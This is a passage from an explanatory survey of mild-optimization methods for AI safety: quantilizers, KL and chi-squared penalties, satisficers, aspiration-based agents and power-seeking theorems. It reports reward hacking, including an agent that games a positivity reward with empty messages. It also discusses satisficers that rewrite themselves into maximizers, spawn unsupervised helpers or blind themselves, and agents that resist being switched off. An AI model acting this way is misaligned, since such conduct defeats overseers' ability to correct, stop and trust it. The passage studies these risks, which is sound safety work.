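There is also an argument that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a short output. Suppose the base distribution is random computer code, so that each extra bit a plan needs halves its probability. The best plan a maximizer can write in $n$ bits has a probability of about $2^{-n}$. A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ keeps only plans that score at least as high as that one, so it does at least as well. Conversely, about one in every $2^n$ random plans is in the top fraction $2^{-n}$, so a maximizer can specify one in about $n$ bits by giving its position in a fixed pseudorandom list. Apart from a constant number of bits, a quantilizer therefore scores as well as a maximizer limited to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is about 20 bits when $q$ is one in a million.

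If a brilliant maximizer could do harm with a short program, then by this argument a quantilizer with a correspondingly small $q$ could too. To be useful, the quantilizer would need a tiny $q$, because random code is almost always useless, and random motor commands would only make a robot twitch on the floor. But $q$ can be much larger when the base distribution comes from people. Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick manage to make coffee half the time. If the score ranks their attempts correctly, a quantilizer with $q = 0.25$ copies only successful ones. It has two bits of choice, which is like picking the best of four human attempts. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust quantilizers with a poor base distribution and a very small $q$, but it gives little reason to distrust those that stay close to what competent people do.

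Repeated choices are a more practical problem. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and at each step a person has an independent one-in-ten chance of making the harmful choice. A person would complete the plan once in ten billion tries on average. A quantilizer that uses $q = 0.1$ at every step could complete it every time if the harmful choice always scores highest, because it can make that choice ten times as likely at each step.

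Designers can avoid this by applying $q = 0.1$ once, to whole plans. The harmful plan then happens at most once in a billion tries. But a useful ten-step plan also becomes at most ten times as likely, a factor of only 1.26 per step.

The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops an intermediate approach for tasks that consist of many decisions. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty added to the reward, and makes an assumption similar to independence between rounds of a repeated game. Under these conditions, computing the best policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximization. An example from another commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* illustrates why the assumption matters. If an agent trades stocks and quantilizes separately each day, correlations between the days could make the total harm much larger than the daily bound suggests.

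### Subtracting a penalty for distance

Developers of language models usually don't pick at random from the top answers. Instead, they train the model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy that maximizes this quantity is

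$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\text{score}(a)/\beta}.$$

A quantilizer multiplies the probabilities of all the actions it keeps by the same factor. With a KL penalty, the factor grows exponentially with the score, so the highest-scoring actions are favored most, and those may be the most overrated. On the ten policies, with the same base probabilities as before, the best $\beta$ is about 4 and gives a true value of 4.7. The best quantilizer gives 6.0, and imitation gives 4.2.

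The KL divergence also sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a single action can become. A divergence of 10 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) is enough for the agent to always take an action that the reference policy takes once in about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$). But the agent can't take an action that the reference policy never takes, because that would make the divergence infinite.

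### When the reference policy is an imitation

In practice, the reference policy usually only approximates the trusted policy, as a language model approximates the people whose writing it learned from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen and colleagues show that this difference can undo the protection. Suppose people never take a certain action, an imitation model gives it a probability of 1%, and an agent copies the model exactly. The model is a good imitation by the usual measure, with a divergence of about 0.01. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. Training an imitator to expect what people do doesn't reliably teach it to rule out what they would never do.

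The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behavior, giving more weight to shorter programs. For any program that fits what people have done so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then does whatever earns a nearly maximal reward. If describing the event, the reward and the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second program starts with about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so data from before the event can't change that ratio.

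Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to reward-maximizing behavior, so an agent can switch entirely to this behavior with a KL divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ were 50, a KL budget of 35 nats for the agent's entire lifetime would allow the switch. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

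No real system imitates people in this way, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the model played the student, and the agent got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent had a fixed budget for KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation.

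With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. Later ones used very little, because the language model had picked up the pattern and predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time. When a separate language model compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85%.

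Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the conversations the model learned from. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than one would expect from its budget. With the same total budget, longer conversations had a smaller divergence per word but at least as large a share of empty messages. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence rather than the average per word. The experiment supports only part of the theory, since silence was a simple pattern, but its high reward wasn't what made it simple.

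They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted person assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses put an action at 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%, and an agent with a finite divergence from the imitator can't take it. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted person. The agent also asks for help less and less over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so the researchers could not test it.

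### Rare outputs with enormous scores

KL penalties have another weakness that remains even if the reference policy is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true value plus error. It proves that some policies have both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

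Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. A score above 10,000 then occurs once in a trillion outputs. An agent that produces such outputs once in a thousand times, and otherwise acts like the reference policy, raises its average score by at least 10. The divergence is only about

$$0.001\times\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}\approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

Using even rarer and higher scores makes the divergence smaller. This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

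If the true value is light-tailed, the theorem shows that it ends up no higher than that of the reference policy, so the agent's apparent improvement isn't real. The theorem doesn't show that the true value becomes terrible, despite the word "catastrophic". Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

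To see which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models for language models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores generally looked light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of divergence from the trusted policy and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest that heavy tails were not yet a problem for models like these, but they are weak evidence about other reward models.

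Gao and colleagues still measured a decline in true value. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and true value are not independent, because the features that fool a reward model also tend to make an answer worse. They also warn about other kinds of reward. For instance, an agent that trades stocks for profit could have this problem because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Designers can prevent it by capping the reward, but then the agent has no reason to care about gains or losses beyond the cap.

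### Penalizing unusual states

Another option is to measure distance from the trusted policy differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends two changes. The first is to compare the situations that the two policies lead to, as well as their actions. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time differs little from a doctor in any single decision, but over time the patient's blood sugar can leave the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing situations is equivalent to comparing actions.

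The second change is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference policy. This penalizes rare behavior much more heavily. The agent in the previous example, which produced one-in-a-trillion outputs once in a thousand times, had a KL divergence of 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million.

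Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ in the situations that the reference policy encounters. They subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, using a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger. They tested this on traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks like those in Pan and colleagues' experiments, except that in the insulin task they took health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. They also tested it on a small tomato-watering task and a language model. The table gives the median true reward for each method at its best penalty strength, and higher is better.

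| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

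Without a penalty, every agent performed far worse than its reference policy. Both penalties prevented this, so most of the protection came from having a fixed reference. The new penalty did better than the usual one in every task, clearly in the insulin and tomato tasks but only slightly for the language model. However, the researchers chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which designers normally can't measure.

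Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but train the agent against the worst possible true reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy. Let $g$ be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under that policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

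$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

With $r = 0.6$, $g = 2$ and $\chi^2 = 5$, this guarantees an improvement of 0.4, compared with 0.35 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. If $\chi^2$ is 8 instead, the guarantee falls to −0.4, so the agent may be worse than the reference policy.

In experiments on the same five kinds of task, Liu and colleagues' agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and were competitive on the true reward. The first result is less surprising because those agents were trained for the worst case. Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the earlier method still entered some states that the reference policy never visits. The penalty for these states should be infinite, but the network that estimates it had not been trained long enough to detect them. More training reduced the problem.

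In states the reference policy never visits, a correlation also provides no information about the true reward, so the worst case is unlimited. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered these states when they calculated worst-case rewards, and reported separately how often agents entered them. Both methods also need a value for $r$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

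### What it costs to stay close

Laidlaw and colleagues' results give some idea of how much performance these methods sacrifice. In the traffic and insulin tasks, agents with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, they achieved 11%. Part of that shortfall comes from the flawed proxy rather than the penalty, but an agent that has to resemble a mediocre policy can't find a very different one that works much better.

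The limits of relying on a trusted policy matter most for the tasks people would most like to give to advanced AI. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas an agent that imitates people's actions depends on what people already know. Cohen and colleagues expect their remedy to allow performance somewhat above human level, but they do not show how to reach the best possible performance.

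In their safety plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues consider making agents optimize less strongly for their target. They do not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance, because this approach restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, even where more optimization would be harmless. They present this as a judgment rather than an experimental result, and say the trade-off needs more research.

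The restriction is so broad because distance from a policy doesn't measure danger. If the reference policy is equally unlikely to propose a new cancer drug and to disable a monitoring system, a KL penalty discourages both equally. The penalty can also be small for harmful behavior if the reference policy already does it fairly often. For example, a model that learned from people who flatter their customers can flatter more and incur only a small penalty.

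## Stopping at good enough

Designers without a trusted policy to stay close to can still set a threshold. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches the threshold, so it doesn't need to search for the highest score. Many everyday requests set a threshold like this. Someone who asks for a flight under $500 doesn't want a program to spend three days looking for one that is $5 cheaper.

### Selling a house

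Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, questioned the economists' picture of a person who ranks every possible outcome, knows how likely each one is, and picks the option with the best average outcome. He saw no evidence that people do these calculations in complicated situations. In his simpler model, people count an outcome as satisfactory if it meets a threshold, called their aspiration level. They look at their options one at a time and take the first one with a satisfactory outcome. A year later, Simon called this behavior "satisficing".

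Suppose someone selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. But offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next, so a threshold makes sense.

A threshold can also save a lot of work. Simon estimated that a chess position in the middle of a game allows about $10^{24}$ sequences of sixteen moves. In the two positions he tried, looking only for a clearly winning line of play meant examining fewer than 100 sequences. And a threshold works when people can't put their goals on a common scale. They can accept a job if its salary, its location and the work itself are each good enough, without deciding how much salary a better location is worth.

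It is less clear where the threshold should come from. Simon shows that a seller who knows the probability of every future offer can calculate the best minimum price to accept each day. This minimum equals the average price the seller would get by rejecting that day's offer and making the best choices afterward, so a seller who uses it as a threshold is still a maximizer. For example, suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must accept the fourth if they reject the first three. The best minimum prices for the first three days are about $16,950, $16,250 and $15,000.

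Real sellers rarely know the probabilities. They start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. More generally, Simon suggests that people's aspiration level rises when they easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't. Lowering the level ensures that they eventually find something acceptable, but raising it can remove the protection a threshold gives. If a climber on the ten policies raised its threshold by one point after every success, it would reach policy 10, as the elitist climber did.

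### Four kinds of satisficer

When results are uncertain, "good enough" can mean several things. Let $U$ be the score and $t$ the threshold. People have used the word "satisficer", or something close to it, for agents that follow any of these rules:

- **Expected score:** accept any option with $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge t$.
- **Capped score:** maximize $\mathbb{E}[\min(U, t)]$, so that points above the threshold count for nothing.
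- **Probability:** maximize $P(U \ge t)$.
- **Exact target:** choose so that $\mathbb{E}[U] = t$.

The table applies them to an agent that makes paperclips, with a threshold of 9.

| Option | Expected score | Expected capped score | Probability of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 | 100% |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 90% |
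| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million, otherwise none | 10 | 0.000009 | 0.0001% |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 10% chance of 9, otherwise none | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

An agent that follows the expected-score rule accepts any of the first four options, including the nearly hopeless gamble. The capped-score and probability rules both rank that gamble last or close to last, but they order the bottom two rows differently. The capped-score rule ranks 8 certain paperclips above the gamble, while the probability rule ranks them below it. An agent with an exact target of 9 accepts the first and third options and rejects the 20 paperclips.

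The capped-score and probability rules still produce maximizers. In the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) points out that an agent with a capped score might obsessively count the paperclips it already has. If it is 99.9% sure it has made nine, it can still raise its expected score by checking again, guarding the paperclips, or making spares. The cap removes the reward for making ever more paperclips, but the agent can still gain from extreme measures to become slightly more certain.

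### Many options can be good enough

In the ten-policy example, policies 7 to 10 all reach a threshold of 7, but their true values are 7, 8, 3 and −20, so the result depends on how the agent chooses among them. It could draw from the base distribution used earlier for quantilizers, which gives a probability of 0.12 to each of policies 1 to 8, 0.03 to policy 9 and 0.01 to policy 10.

| How the agent chooses an acceptable policy | Average true value |
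|---|---|
| Climbs from policy 5 one step at a time and stops at the first acceptable policy | 7 |
| Draws from the base distribution until it gets an acceptable policy | 6.0 |
| Picks one of the four at random, with equal chances | −0.5 |
| Picks the one with the highest score | −20 |

All four agents satisfy the same threshold. Capping the score at 7 wouldn't separate them, because the four policies would then have equal scores. The agent that draws from the base distribution does well because people rarely choose the bad policies. It is equivalent to a quantilizer with $q = 0.28$, so the same limit on expected hidden harm applies. The climber does well because it reaches policy 7 first. If it had started at policy 10, it would have stopped there.

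The choice of threshold matters too. At a threshold of 9, the climber ends with a true value of 3, and drawing from the base distribution gives an average of −2.75. Designers who see only the scores can't tell that 7 is safe for the climber and 9 is not, and they have the same difficulty with early stopping.

Simon recognized that the order of search can decide the outcome. If a chess player takes the first winning move they find, an observer can hardly predict which move that will be without knowing the order in which the player considers moves. This is harmless with human players, who consider only ordinary chess moves, but an AI system might consider much stranger options.

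Armstrong later concluded that this undefined behavior was the real problem with satisficers. Suppose an agent only has to press a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else, or it could turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both options satisfy the threshold equally. Designers who want the agent to do the minimum necessary have to define "minimum" separately.

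### Whether satisficers become maximizers

Armstrong's original argument concerns agents that follow the expected-score rule and can rewrite their own code. Unless others punish an agent for being a maximizer, a maximizer of $U$ achieves an expected score at least as high as a satisficer's. So if a satisficer can reach its threshold by a complicated plan, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and then working out the plan, which may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

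This shows that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer. The title makes a stronger claim, that satisficers want to do it. A commenter supplied an example in which that is true:

1. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss.
2. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips.
3. If she wins, the host offers her 9. If she turns them down, she gets 10.

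As a satisficer, Sally will take the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected score before the toss is $(8+9)/2 = 8.5$. If she became a maximizer, she would wait for the 10, and her expected score would be $(8+10)/2 = 9$. Only the second expected score meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

Some commenters replied that Sally could choose a complete plan before the toss. The plan "turn down the 9" has an expected score of 9, so she can adopt it without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this as support for the conclusion, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. Another commenter pointed out that satisficers and maximizers differ whenever several plans reach the threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, both of Sally's plans would be acceptable, and she could choose between them by some other rule, such as preferring the less drastic one. The game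 show forces her to maximize only because her threshold equals the best plan's expected score. More generally, an agent with an ambitious threshold has few options besides maximizing.

Other replies changed the definition. If Sally's score is capped at 9, the last paperclip is worth nothing to her, both plans have a value of 8.5, and she has no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped score is already a maximizer, and the two sides agreed they were mostly arguing about words.

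The conclusion also depends on what else the agent can build. One commenter worried less about satisficers rewriting themselves than about satisficers creating a maximizing helper to gather resources. The helper might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its goal. Requiring that the expected score never fall below the threshold again doesn't help either. According to Armstrong, the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once satisfied, because it would then never receive bad news.

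Armstrong later found that some agents that don't maximize also don't tend to become maximizers. For example, an agent that aims for an average of exactly 8.5 paperclips on the game show would miss its target if it became a maximizer, because its average would rise to 9.

### Aiming at an exact amount

*Aspiration-Based Designs 2: Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* (Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) develops agents of this kind. The agent has a measurement, such as the number of apples in a household, and a target for that measurement's expected total at the end of a task. A higher value need not be better, so the measurement could also be a temperature or a client's weight.

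If safety doesn't matter, an agent can easily reach a target on average by following the maximizing policy with some probability and the minimizing policy otherwise. Heitzig and colleagues explain that this would be catastrophic. If asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level, such an agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. With the ten policies, an agent can reach an average score of 7 by choosing policy 1 a third of the time and policy 10 otherwise, but the average true value is then −13.

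Their algorithm is meant to use less extreme actions. Before it starts, the agent uses a model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that it could reach from each state and after each action. Then it repeats these steps:

1. For each action, it takes the value closest to the current target that it could still reach after that action.
2. It picks one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
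3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. It carries out the chosen action, sees what happens, and sets a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals that are now possible.

In their example, an AI butler can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time. At the market it can buy three or six apples. The expected number of apples is therefore between 3 and 6 if it walks, between 2 and 4 if it takes the bus, and 0 if it stays at home.

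Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. The butler might pick walking and staying at home as its two actions. Walking can't give fewer than three apples, so it walks with a probability of 5/6 and buys three. Or it might pick the bus, which reaches the market two thirds of the time. The butler can buy three to six apples there, so taking the bus can give an average of anywhere from 2 to 4. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range, so if the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The butler then buys six apples with a probability of 1/4 and three otherwise, which keeps the overall average at 2.5.

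Heitzig and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the target on average whenever the target is feasible and the world model is correct. The random choice in step 3 is designed to preserve the average. Step 4 preserves it because the lowest possible totals in the next states average out to the lowest total for the action, and likewise for the highest, so the same holds for any fixed position between the two. The proof extends this result to every step by working backward from the end of the task.

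The guarantee covers only the average of the chosen measurement. Step 2 of the algorithm doesn't specify which two actions to choose, so an agent could still pick extreme ones. The agent also has to work out what a maximizer could achieve, because that determines the upper end of each range. In some cases, such as when neither action can reach the target by itself, the agent has to follow the maximizing or minimizing policy for the rest of the task.

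### From learning to planning

Heitzig's project began with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method in which an agent learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The researchers modified it so that the agent would aim for a target. Early versions showed promise when the agent repeatedly chose among a few options with random rewards, but did poorly in more complex tasks.

Aiming for a target requires more accurate estimates than maximizing does. Suppose two actions are really worth 20 and 40, but an agent that is still learning estimates them at 2 and 4. A maximizer still chooses correctly, because it only needs to know which action is better. An agent aiming for 4 picks the action it estimates at 4, which is really worth 40. In the experiments, agents underestimated their rewards early in training, chose actions that were too rewarding, and overshot their targets. The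 method also needed several estimates that depended on one another and on the policy, which made learning unstable.

The researchers then switched to planning with a given model of the world. This worked much better and let them study how the agent makes decisions separately from how it learns. But the hardest part of the problem is then getting an accurate model, since the guarantee holds only if the model predicts correctly. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues think learning could still supply the necessary estimates, and they report encouraging preliminary results for a single measurement.

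### Using the freedom to choose

Dima and colleagues extend the algorithm to several measurements at once. The target becomes a set of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mix of apples and oranges for at most €1 each. The set can also limit probabilities, such as a 95% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of an accident.

With $d$ measurements, the agent needs $d+1$ reference policies whose average results surround an acceptable point. For two measurements, these results form a triangle around the point. At each step, the agent picks one action freely and several others that shift the average in different directions. It makes the free choice as likely as possible while the others can still offset its effect on the average.

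When several actions are adequate, safety rules can guide the choice among them. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing at random, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, which is not the case for the ten policies. Heitzig prefers explicit safety criteria to plain randomness for the same reason.

One proposed criterion, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. For a state $s$, with $H(s,a)$ as the potential after action $a$, it is

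$$H(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{H(s,a)}.$$

If an agent has two buttons with fixed, harmless effects, the potential is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. If one of the buttons instead leads to any of 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the potential is $\ln 1001 \approx 6.9$, whether or not the agent intends to press it. An agent that prefers low potential therefore tends to avoid situations in which a malfunction could have very unpredictable effects. But the criterion measures unpredictability rather than harm, so a button that always destroys a city in the same way adds no more to the potential than one with a fixed, harmless effect.

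Dima and colleagues also suggest preferring actions with less variable results, or actions close to a default policy learned from people. They advise having the agent choose at random, favoring actions that score better on these criteria, because always choosing the best-scoring action would bring back the problems of maximizing. They offer the criteria as heuristics and do not prove that following them prevents harm. Heitzig, too, regards the design as a possible ingredient of safety rather than a complete solution. An agent with the goal of making only a limited number of paperclips can still come into conflict with people who might stop it. Whether such an agent seeks power depends partly on how easily a new goal would redirect it.

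### Is it just hill climbing?

Someone objected to an early description of Heitzig's project, arguing that an agent that keeps improving until it reaches a limit is a hill climber, and that hill climbing is a form of optimization. Heitzig replied that a series of improvements can have a limit that isn't a maximum of any kind. For example, two agents might compete, each wanting only to do better than the other. If their first improvement is half a point, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the score never rises by more than one point in total, even if far higher scores are available.

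The reply is correct, but it doesn't cover the usual keep-if-better loop, which accepts an improvement of any size. The competing agents stay below a limit because they deliberately choose ever smaller improvements. This requires fine control over the score and helps only if the dangerous policies are more than one point away. The person who raised the objection accepted the reply but wondered whether such an agent is in practice equivalent to a hill climber with a different goal, one that heavily penalizes scoring more than a point above the start.

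In a mathematical sense, every program maximizes some function, such as one that equals 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else. Heitzig considers this trivial, because the function is defined after the behavior and plays no part in producing it. On this view, safety depends on whether the agent or its training searches for the maximum of a function that someone chose beforehand.

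### Satisficing with unknown rewards

The ten-policy table lists every score, but a real agent usually has to find out by trial which options are good enough. Researchers study this problem with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, each of which gives random rewards around an unknown average. Researchers usually measure failure by regret, which is the gap between the best arm's average reward and the chosen arm's average reward, added up over all the agent's choices.

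A maximizer has to return to neglected arms now and then in case one is better than it seemed, so its regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) show in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* that a satisficer can avoid this. If it only needs to be sufficiently sure that an arm meets its threshold, it can stop exploring once it has enough evidence, and its regret, measured by that standard, can stay below a fixed limit however long it runs.

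A later measure, S-regret, counts only how far the average reward of the chosen arm falls below the threshold $S$. If the best arm pays 0.7 on average and the threshold is 0.4, an agent that always picks an arm paying 0.5 has an ordinary regret of 0.2 per trial but no S-regret. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) describes a method that keeps S-regret below a constant if at least one arm is good enough. The method relies on an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for maximizing, to propose an arm, and then samples that arm repeatedly to test it against the threshold.

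These results are about how quickly an agent can find a good enough score, assuming the reward is what people want. With the ten policies and a threshold of 7, an agent that always chose policy 10 would have no S-regret.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examine what happens when no arm is good enough. Their agent gives each arm the value

$$I_i=\rho_i\,(\bar r_i-S),$$

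where $\rho_i$ is the arm's share of all trials so far and $\bar r_i$ its average observed reward, and chooses the arm with the highest value. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.5 over 90 trials and arm B has averaged 0.3 over 10. With a threshold of 0.4, A has a value of 0.09 and B has −0.01, so the agent stays with A. With a threshold of 0.8, A has −0.27 and B has −0.05, so it switches to B. The agent sticks to what it knows when it is satisfied and tries neglected options when it isn't. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to foraging animals, which tend to take more risks when they are not getting enough food.

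Adding $S$ to each value doesn't change which one is highest, and gives

$$q_i=(1-\rho_i)\,S+\rho_i\,\bar r_i.$$

This resembles a Bayesian estimate in which the agent initially expects every arm's reward to equal the aspiration level and weights the evidence from each arm by that arm's share of trials. If the agent stops choosing an arm, its estimate for that arm drifts back toward the aspiration level, even though it keeps all its data.

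An unattainable threshold keeps the agent exploring forever. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, the two values balance when A gets 62.5% of the trials and B, the worse arm, gets 37.5%. Shinriki and colleagues saw the same pattern in 1,000 simulations with eight arms that paid either 0 or 1. When the threshold was set to 1, regret grew linearly.

With a well-chosen threshold, the agent had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺, another satisficing method. But the researchers had set that threshold halfway between the true averages of the two best arms, so only the best arm was good enough. This makes satisficing the same as maximizing, and it requires knowing both averages in advance.

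When a threshold turns out to be too high, Shinriki and colleagues let the agent lower its level as evidence accumulates, much as Simon's seller lowers the asking price. The new level is slightly above the best average observed so far, and the gap shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that the other arms are worse. In the example, the level falls from 0.8 to about 0.66 after 10 trials of B. If B still averages 0.3 after 30 trials, the level falls to about 0.52, and the agent goes back to A. In the simulations with a threshold of 1, this version had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺ because it concentrates on the arm with the highest observed average, as a maximizer would.

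## Power-seeking, and the goals of the policy that is kept

Settling for good enough may not stop an agent from seeking power, because nearly every goal gives it some reason to stay active. For example, an agent that wants to make only nine paperclips can't make them if someone switches it off first. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a version of this claim in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If the second set is larger, most goals lead the agent to it, which usually means staying active and keeping options open.

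### Three outcomes in a video game

In their example, Pac-Man has a ghost on his left. If he goes left, he dies. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the agent's goal assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. The table lists all six orders, for a maximizer and for a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

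| Death | Apple | Cherry | Maximizer's choice | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | 1 |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases, and the satisficer survives with an average probability of 2/3, the same share. The satisficer's tendency to survive is milder in one respect, since survival is more likely than death in only two cases and equally likely in the other four.

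Even an agent that tries to minimize utility survives in four cases, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive. This assumes the agent can bring about the outcome it picks. An agent that pressed buttons at random would probably run into the ghost.

For the general theorem, let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that an agent with goal $\theta$ brings about an outcome in the set $A$, and let $B$ be another set of outcomes. Suppose that for every goal that makes $A$ more likely than $B$, there are $n$ ways of rearranging the goal's utilities that make $B$ more likely, and that all the rearranged goals are different. Then, among all the rearrangements of any goal,

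$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta) > p(A\mid\theta)\} \;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta : p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta)\}.$$

The proof works by counting. In the Pac-Man example, $A$ is death, $B$ is the two fruits, and $n$ is 2, because death can swap utilities with the apple or the cherry. The maximizer chooses death in the first two rows of the table, and swapping the utilities in those rows produces the other four rows. If survival led to 500 outcomes instead of two, the maximizer would choose survival for at least 500 times as many goals as it would choose death.

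Turner and Tadepalli show that the result also covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes agents that draw several outcomes at random and keep the best, and quantilizers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. So optimizing less strongly is not enough to remove the tendency.

### Procedures that are hard to retarget

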